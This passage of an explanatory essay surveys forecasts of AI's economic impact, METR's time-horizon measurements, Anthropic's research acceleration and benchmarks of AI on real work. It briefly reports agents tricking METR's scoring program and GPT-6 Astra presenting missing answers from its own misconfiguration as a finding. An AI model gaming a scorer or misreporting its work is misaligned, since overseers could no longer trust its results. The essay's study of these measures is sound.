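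Economists who take weak links seriously still disagree widely about their effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied past growth in important American sectors and found that, on a given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automating a task therefore brings gains for years, because the machine keeps improving at it faster than a person would. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect AI to raise output by only 4 percent by 2040, with explosive growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

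The simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also include weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6, but growth in them can still exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated just 30 percent of useful tasks. Weak links therefore rule out very fast growth only when automation or investment is slow.

### What people will want, and who will pay

Most of these models describe what an economy could supply. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Diane Coyle (2026) objects that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a problem stops driving growth once it is solved. In the mid-nineteenth century, an hour of good reading light cost about three hours' wages. By the late twentieth century, it cost less than half a second's wages. Electricity generation is only about 2 percent of Britain's economy, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects cheap AI to shrink as a share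 of the economy too, while people spend more on trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

This is the Baumol effect seen from the buyer's side, and it is a good reason not to equate the AI industry's growth with the economy's. We can't infer from it how fast the whole economy will grow. Electricity made people vastly richer even though its share is small, and Coyle thinks AI could dramatically speed up discovery in health, materials and energy.

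Her argument also raises a problem of measurement. Growth statistics weight products by their prices, so a product that becomes almost free counts for little however much people enjoy it. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, is only weakly related to prosperity across different possible technological futures. If Trammell is right, AI could transform daily life without measured growth ever reaching double digits.

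Buyers also need money, and AI workers would not spend wages as human workers do. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas traces this worry to writers such as Martin Ford, who argued that mass production must decline under full automation because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. The owners of AI could keep demand up by spending their profits or investing them in more machines. But they may already have all they want, and firms have little reason to build factories for customers who cannot pay. Governments could prevent the shortfall by taxing the owners and supporting everyone else, so this obstacle depends largely on policy.

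The cyber assumption seems the least important of the five in ordinary circumstances. To pull growth down from 15 percent to below 10, attacks would have to wipe out about 5 percent of the economy's output, and do more damage every year to keep growth that low. Attacks that bad would be a catastrophe, and slower growth would be a minor part of the harm.

### From 0.07 points a year to 15 percent

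Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, who built it up from individual tasks. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* contrasts this method with Amodei's top-down predictions.

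Acemoglu estimates that about 20 percent of work in the American economy, by value, consists of tasks that AI can affect. He expects firms to find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work, and estimates that AI lowers the cost of this work by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over the decade, which Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* gives as about 0.07 percentage points a year.

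The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the result is only as accurate as its inputs. Another forecast in Cunningham's compendium uses nearly the same method. It assumes that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy and that AI makes it 30 percent more productive, which gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. This gain is about 25 times the first, mainly because the forecast assumes that AI will affect 60 percent of work rather than 4.6 percent.

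Acemoglu's estimates of the savings per task come from early experiments with chatbots, and AI has improved a great deal since. He also left out AI's effect on science because he considered large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he dismissed this effect in a single sentence, even though it is probably the most powerful way AI could affect the economy.

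Korinek and colleagues designed their model for the Anthropic Institute to show such differences. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. From these choices, the model calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

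| Scenario | GDP growth by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% a year | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 5.4% a year | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 15.4% a year | 32% higher |

Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that in the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but companies do not use it everywhere they could. In the extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at most knowledge work and creates almost no new tasks for them, but it still performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work in 2030. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

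In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while all other workers, such as electricians and builders, earn 34 percent more because their work is the weak link. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which might end that advantage.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so we should expect a calm labour market in 2026 both in the modest scenario and in the early part of the extreme one. The researchers asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

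Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one that projects a 4 percent gain by 2040. One model gives a 32 percent gain by 2030 and the other a tiny one because of different assumptions about AI, not different views of how economies work.

### Would self-improving AI end the delay?

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect those assumptions about AI to change suddenly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries and the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, which make better AI possible. He said in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026).

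Such a loop speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all AI research, and the first doubling of its quality takes twelve months. The improved AI does twice as much research per month, but the easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work and arrives in nine months. The one after that takes less than seven. If this continued, its quality would double without limit within four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, the second would take eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, and progress would keep slowing.

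Research has weak links too. If experiments that AI cannot shorten take up a tenth of research time, AI can never make research more than ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and that it is harder for new ideas to catch on in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but sees no sign of it in the field's present pace. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued that AI improves fastest at work whose results a computer can check, so self-improvement might produce faster and cheaper systems but not more creative ones.

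Even if the loop works, its gains have to spread from the laboratory to the rest of the economy. Korinek and colleagues found, to their surprise, that faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. AI speeds up the thinking in research but not the physical work, and new ideas take time to accumulate. But the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce an explosion of the kind Clark describes. Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound, so it is weak evidence against such an explosion.

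The AI Futures Project believes that superhuman AI would overcome the remaining bottlenecks, because it would need far less data than today's systems and could persuade bureaucracies to cooperate. Such an AI could also learn about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day, so the project expects AI to acquire practical knowledge as it does other skills.

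Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the system, so no improvement to its design can remove them. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people and organisations, and societies will not and should not let companies scale these up quickly. Some tasks also have limits that intelligence cannot overcome. For example, chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast for a year ahead, and Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar. He also argues that today's AI has great economic potential, and that firms will realise it over a couple of decades even if models stop improving.

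The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles. In developing a cancer drug, for example, a superhuman AI could choose better candidates, so that fewer trials failed, and write the application to the regulator overnight. It could not learn in one year how many patients survive for five. But the regulator could decide to approve the drug on less evidence, and might do so if early results were spectacular or a rival country had already approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no laboratory can remove the regulator's requirements by itself. Their assumption that the people who control such obstacles will keep behaving as they do now is weaker, especially for the armed forces and the AI companies themselves, where the AI Futures Project expects adoption to matter most.

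In the adoption model, the dispute is about whether *c* can change *m*. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI mostly raises the share of tasks it could do, while the midpoint of adoption stays decades away. The AI Futures Project thinks sufficiently good AI brings the midpoint forward. Self-improvement would end the delay quickly if the AI Futures Project is right and if AI can take over physical work or produce good substitutes for it. If either condition fails, the loop could run as Clark describes and national growth might still stay in single digits for years. Testing whether these conditions hold requires evidence about real firms and machines.

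Neither condition has to hold for AI to do great harm. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place, but somebody could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

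## How fast AI itself is improving

Nobody knows what share of the economy's tasks AI can do, or how fast that share is rising. Researchers can only give AI systems particular tasks and count how many they complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made the best-known attempt to turn such counts into a rate of progress. It estimates each system's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

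### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's researchers begin with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can check the result of each task. They hire professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then average the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable human time, they use an expert's estimate.

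An AI agent, a model with software tools that let it work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores. Finally, they fit a curve to the results. Agents tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer, and the curve describes how quickly their success falls off:

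chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. When *t* equals *H*, the agent's chance of success is one half. An agent with an *H* of four hours and a *b* of 1 has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. It has a 20 percent chance of completing a sixteen-hour task.

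A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even odds of success are an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

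The people METR times are also new to each task. An employee who already knew the project would often need much less time, so a four-hour horizon covers less than half a day of that employee's work. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that agents doing real research at OpenAI and Google are reliable only on far shorter tasks.

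### Growth of about tenfold a year

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The estimate rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

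Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more tasks, including more long ones, and found faster growth in recent years.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
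|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 7-fold (5 to 11) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two newer estimates. That is three and a third doublings a year, or about tenfold growth, so a one-hour horizon would become ten hours after one year and a hundred after two. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, also put growth at about tenfold a year. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly expanding *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but could not keep doing so once it used a sizeable share of their computing power.

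METR saw no such slowdown by November 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

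### Why tests wear out

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the researchers could not tell how much harder a task it could have managed. Their interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." GPT-5's horizon was three hours, so the increase over six months could be less than one doubling or more than four.

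The formula shows why the estimates become so unstable. If *b* is 1, an agent that completes 98 percent of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 49 hours, and an agent that completes 99 percent has a horizon of 99 hours, so one more success in a hundred roughly doubles the result. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but paying people to do them is expensive, and in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

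The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense, because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and AI progress would look slower than it is.

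Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it exaggerates how much the models improved, but the growth since o1 is not inflated in this way.

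SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, lost its value for other reasons. It gives a model problems from real software projects and runs automatic checks on the model's code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

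Together, these two faults can make a higher score a bad sign. Suppose the checks for 10 of a test's 100 problems reject correct solutions. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 90, and it can score higher only by giving the particular answer that a faulty check accepts, perhaps because it saw that answer in training.

Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. But Benzinga (2026) reports that it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer detected further improvement.

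### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR investigate the question with internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

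METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

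METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own.

If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's central guess is just below that speedup, and its range of uncertainty extends well above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR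 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

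Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anyone can examine the published index scores and argue about the trend, but because of the redactions, hardly anyone can examine the reasoning behind the 80 percent. The share that METR credits to AI therefore deserves less confidence than the acceleration itself. So does METR's finding that no bottleneck seems likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, because METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it saw more data, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

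### Proofs that were on no test

Mathematics provides evidence of AI progress that does not depend on benchmarks or companies' private data. By July 2026, somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Rodriguez notes that the problem had been unsolved for 87 years. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

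In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

No model could have memorised these answers, because nobody had them. The results also show that recent progress is more than better scores on familiar tests. They are less useful for measuring speed, because two famous problems are too few to calculate a doubling time and the public hears mostly about successful attempts. Computers can also check proofs, so we can't infer from success in mathematics how fast AI is improving at work that computers can't check.

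### What kind of acceleration is it?

On the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that AI will soon transform the economy, lists several less dramatic explanations for METR's findings. For example, the acceleration could be a one-time jump, or companies could have tuned their models to the measures. METR also says, in the report that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, and underestimated it if growth has sped up again in recent months.

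If the change is lasting, it could come from recursive self-improvement. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a doubled pace refutes the strictest claims about bottlenecks in this feedback loop, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Simple arithmetic supports this. If steps that AI cannot speed up had taken more than half of research time, AI could not have doubled the pace. But even if those steps had taken only a third, they would still limit the speed-up to threefold.

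Davidson also thinks that sceptics cannot rule out the loop entirely by crediting the acceleration to something else. If AI did not supply much of the extra research, a given amount of research must be producing more progress than before, which would strengthen a different part of the loop. That follows if progress has become easier in general, but not if Anthropic was only catching up with its competitors, as Naam thinks it partly was. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

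Claude Mythos, the first of a new and larger family of Anthropic models, is an obvious candidate for the one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the later unreleased models are too good to fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits well. In that case the acceleration is real but smaller than METR's central estimate.

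Later data should help distinguish these readings. The index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. A single jump of 14 points followed by a return to 15 points a year would give the same rise after one year as a steady 29 points a year. After two years, in October 2027, the index would have risen by 44 points with the single jump and 58 with the steady faster pace. A feedback loop that was gaining strength would produce a rise of more than 58 points. If Anthropic was catching up with other leading developers, its progress should slow to their pace once it has drawn level.

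The two complaints about the measures can imply errors in opposite directions. A saturated test usually hides progress because a system near the top of the scale has little room to raise its score, though a few lucky successes there can also look like a large gain. Tuning models to a test makes progress look faster than it is. METR's lower figure for all developers is hard to interpret for this reason. It might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Outside researchers could check for tuning by writing new tests after a model has finished training and keeping them from its developer. If the model's lead over older models shrinks on the new tests, tuning explains part of the acceleration.

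Hanson's own argument holds even if the numbers are right. Like Narayanan, Hanson finds it plausible that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results. A computer can't automatically check whether a research direction is a good choice, and often nobody knows for months. Hanson therefore expects even an explosion in mathematical and coding ability to take decades to spread through the economy.

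METR's tests of judgement support Hanson, but when METR compared time horizons across domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If judgement follows that pattern, AI is behind in such work but improving at a similar rate. METR can test this by repeating the tasks it introduced in November. If coding horizons grow tenfold for another year and METR's staff still find none of the AI-designed tests useful, Hanson's explanation will look much stronger. If they start using many of the tests, the gains are spreading to work that a computer can't check.

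## How AI performs on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but most work has neither. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* described the resulting puzzle. The best models at the time could already do many hour-long tasks, yet billions of people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

### Ten steps at 90 percent

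Suppose an AI agent prepares a firm's monthly accounts in ten steps, each depending on the one before, and gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It would score 90 percent on a test of single steps but finish the accounts correctly only about 35 percent of the time, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35.

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. The single-step test measures skill at bookkeeping steps well, but even when scored without mistakes, it is a bad measure of ability to do the accounts.

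*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task. If an agent does a set of accounts in ten steps, it has to get each step right about 99 percent of the time to finish the accounts correctly 90 percent of the time. An agent that gets each step right only 90 percent of the time could reach that level without getting better at bookkeeping. If it noticed every mistake and had one more try, it would fail a step only if both tries failed, which would happen 1 percent of the time. An agent's ability to recognise its own errors can therefore matter as much as its skill.

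METR's best-known time horizons are based on a 50 percent success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a graph of such figures does not address reliable performance "at all". He was responding to a horizon of about sixteen hours for Claude Mythos. At 80 percent success, the horizon was about four hours. If METR's curve kept the same shape at higher success rates, the horizon at 99 percent would be about ten minutes, but nobody has the data to check this.

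METR also notes that, unlike in real work, agents in its tasks do not have to coordinate with anyone, seldom have to conserve a limited resource, and face a penalty for few of their mistakes. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because newer models do better than older ones on real commissions as well as on METR's tasks.

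### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one project, the agent has to use a voiceover recording to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

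The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that runs the index with Scale Labs, reported much higher scores the next year in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

| Agent | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
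|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the early rise came from running the models in a better setup. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. The models themselves therefore improved less than the table suggests, though an employer would benefit from the better setup too.

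The average project in the index cost $600. If Fable 5 had spent its whole $150 budget on every attempt, each acceptable project would have cost roughly $950, counting the failures. The improvement to a success rate of 41.3 percent lowers that estimate to about $360 with the same budget. The real costs could be quite different, because $150 is the maximum and the projects that agents complete may be the cheaper ones. The client also has to pay somebody to separate the good work from the bad.

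That last job is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and current agents are weak at that kind of work.

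### Working as an Epoch employee

Employees often have to work out what is needed and where to find it, whereas freelancers usually get a brief and the necessary files. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the information a new hire would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

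In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the job, because they may have met mainly the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

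One of GPT-6 Astra's failures shows why errors that an agent doesn't notice are so harmful. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A human researcher might have made the same mistake, but would probably have become suspicious when a fifth of the answers were missing.

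Epoch ran another trial in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee, although those two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task from the October round after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and staff now partly automate that work. Dropping such tasks is a sensible way to find out what AI still cannot do, but if Epoch keeps doing it, the finding that no model meets the standard could remain true for years while AI takes over much of the staff's work.

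AI does even worse on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model at launch completed 12 percent of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The finance tasks involve a fictional company takeover, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

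Kan and colleagues deliberately chose fields where the strongest models would be most valuable, and some models' safety filters lowered their scores in cybersecurity and biology, so the 12 percent is not an estimate of how much ordinary work AI can do. The test is more useful as evidence of whether models can find the context they need. OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, GDPval, puts every necessary detail in the prompt, so a model can do well on it even if it can't find information itself.

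### Getting it right every time

Narayanan's group at Princeton suspected that firms were slow to use AI agents partly because they had noticed a weakness that benchmarks missed. Potential users name reliability as their main concern, so the group measured it separately from capability. In the keynote he posted on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divided reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
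- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds after a small change in its surroundings.
- *Calibration* is whether it can tell if it did the task correctly.
- *Operational safety* is whether people can recover from its failures, which they may be unable to do if it has deleted a company's database.

An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks the group examined distinguished between these cases.

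The group tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The two measures are not strictly comparable. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, for instance, so a new agent can be much more useful than an old one without being more consistent. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that firms can leave agents unsupervised once they become more accurate.

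ShellBench, a test from November 2026, measured consistency by running each task three times under identical conditions. The tasks are personal errands in a simulated setting with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10 percent of the attempts that got the right result still broke a safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40 percent of the time.

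Weak visual perception also holds agents back, which matters because people do most office work by looking at a screen. METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. If poor vision limits many kinds of work, better vision could improve agents' performance on all of them at the same time, and progress on real work might be more sudden than the reliability figures suggest.

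### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs in their own research. OpenAI released monthly data in September 2026 and a longer series in November, and Google published a similar chart for a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's work greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Naam compares these figures with the trend, using a rule of thumb that the 80 percent time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule predicts horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as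 the companies' figures. The original AI 2027 scenario implies tasks more than 100 times as long as those in the companies' data.

Much of this gap could come from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, while an experienced employee may finish far sooner. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a factor of 5 to 18 for this difference. If OpenAI's 16 minutes is how long its own staff take, a newcomer might need between 80 minutes and almost five hours for the same task. The gap at OpenAI would then shrink from 33-fold to between two- and sevenfold.

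Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI 2027 team had warned of such a difference, but puts it at no more than tenfold. Even after a tenfold adjustment, a gap of more than threefold remains, perhaps because real tasks are messier. The adjustment doesn't matter to an employer, who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time AI can save. It matters only for deciding whether METR's trend is wrong or describes a different kind of task.

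Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. A fixed difference between newcomers and experienced staff cannot explain a widening gap. If the gap instead stayed at 33-fold, it would equal about five doublings. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would do the same work inside OpenAI about eighteen months later than the trend predicts.

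This evidence covers only four months at one company, because Google's chart has no earlier period for comparison. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, staff may hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. The other side of the comparison is also uncertain, because the rule of thumb comes from older models and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing each new model on the same set of old internal tasks. For now, there is better evidence for the size of the gap than for its growth.

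The Remote Labor Index raises a different problem for forecasts based on time horizons, because agents are no less likely to succeed at the projects in it that would take a person longer. They can take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. No single time horizon describes what AI can do across such a mixture of work, so extending METR's curve cannot show when AI will be able to do that work.

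### Does skill at mathematics and coding carry over?

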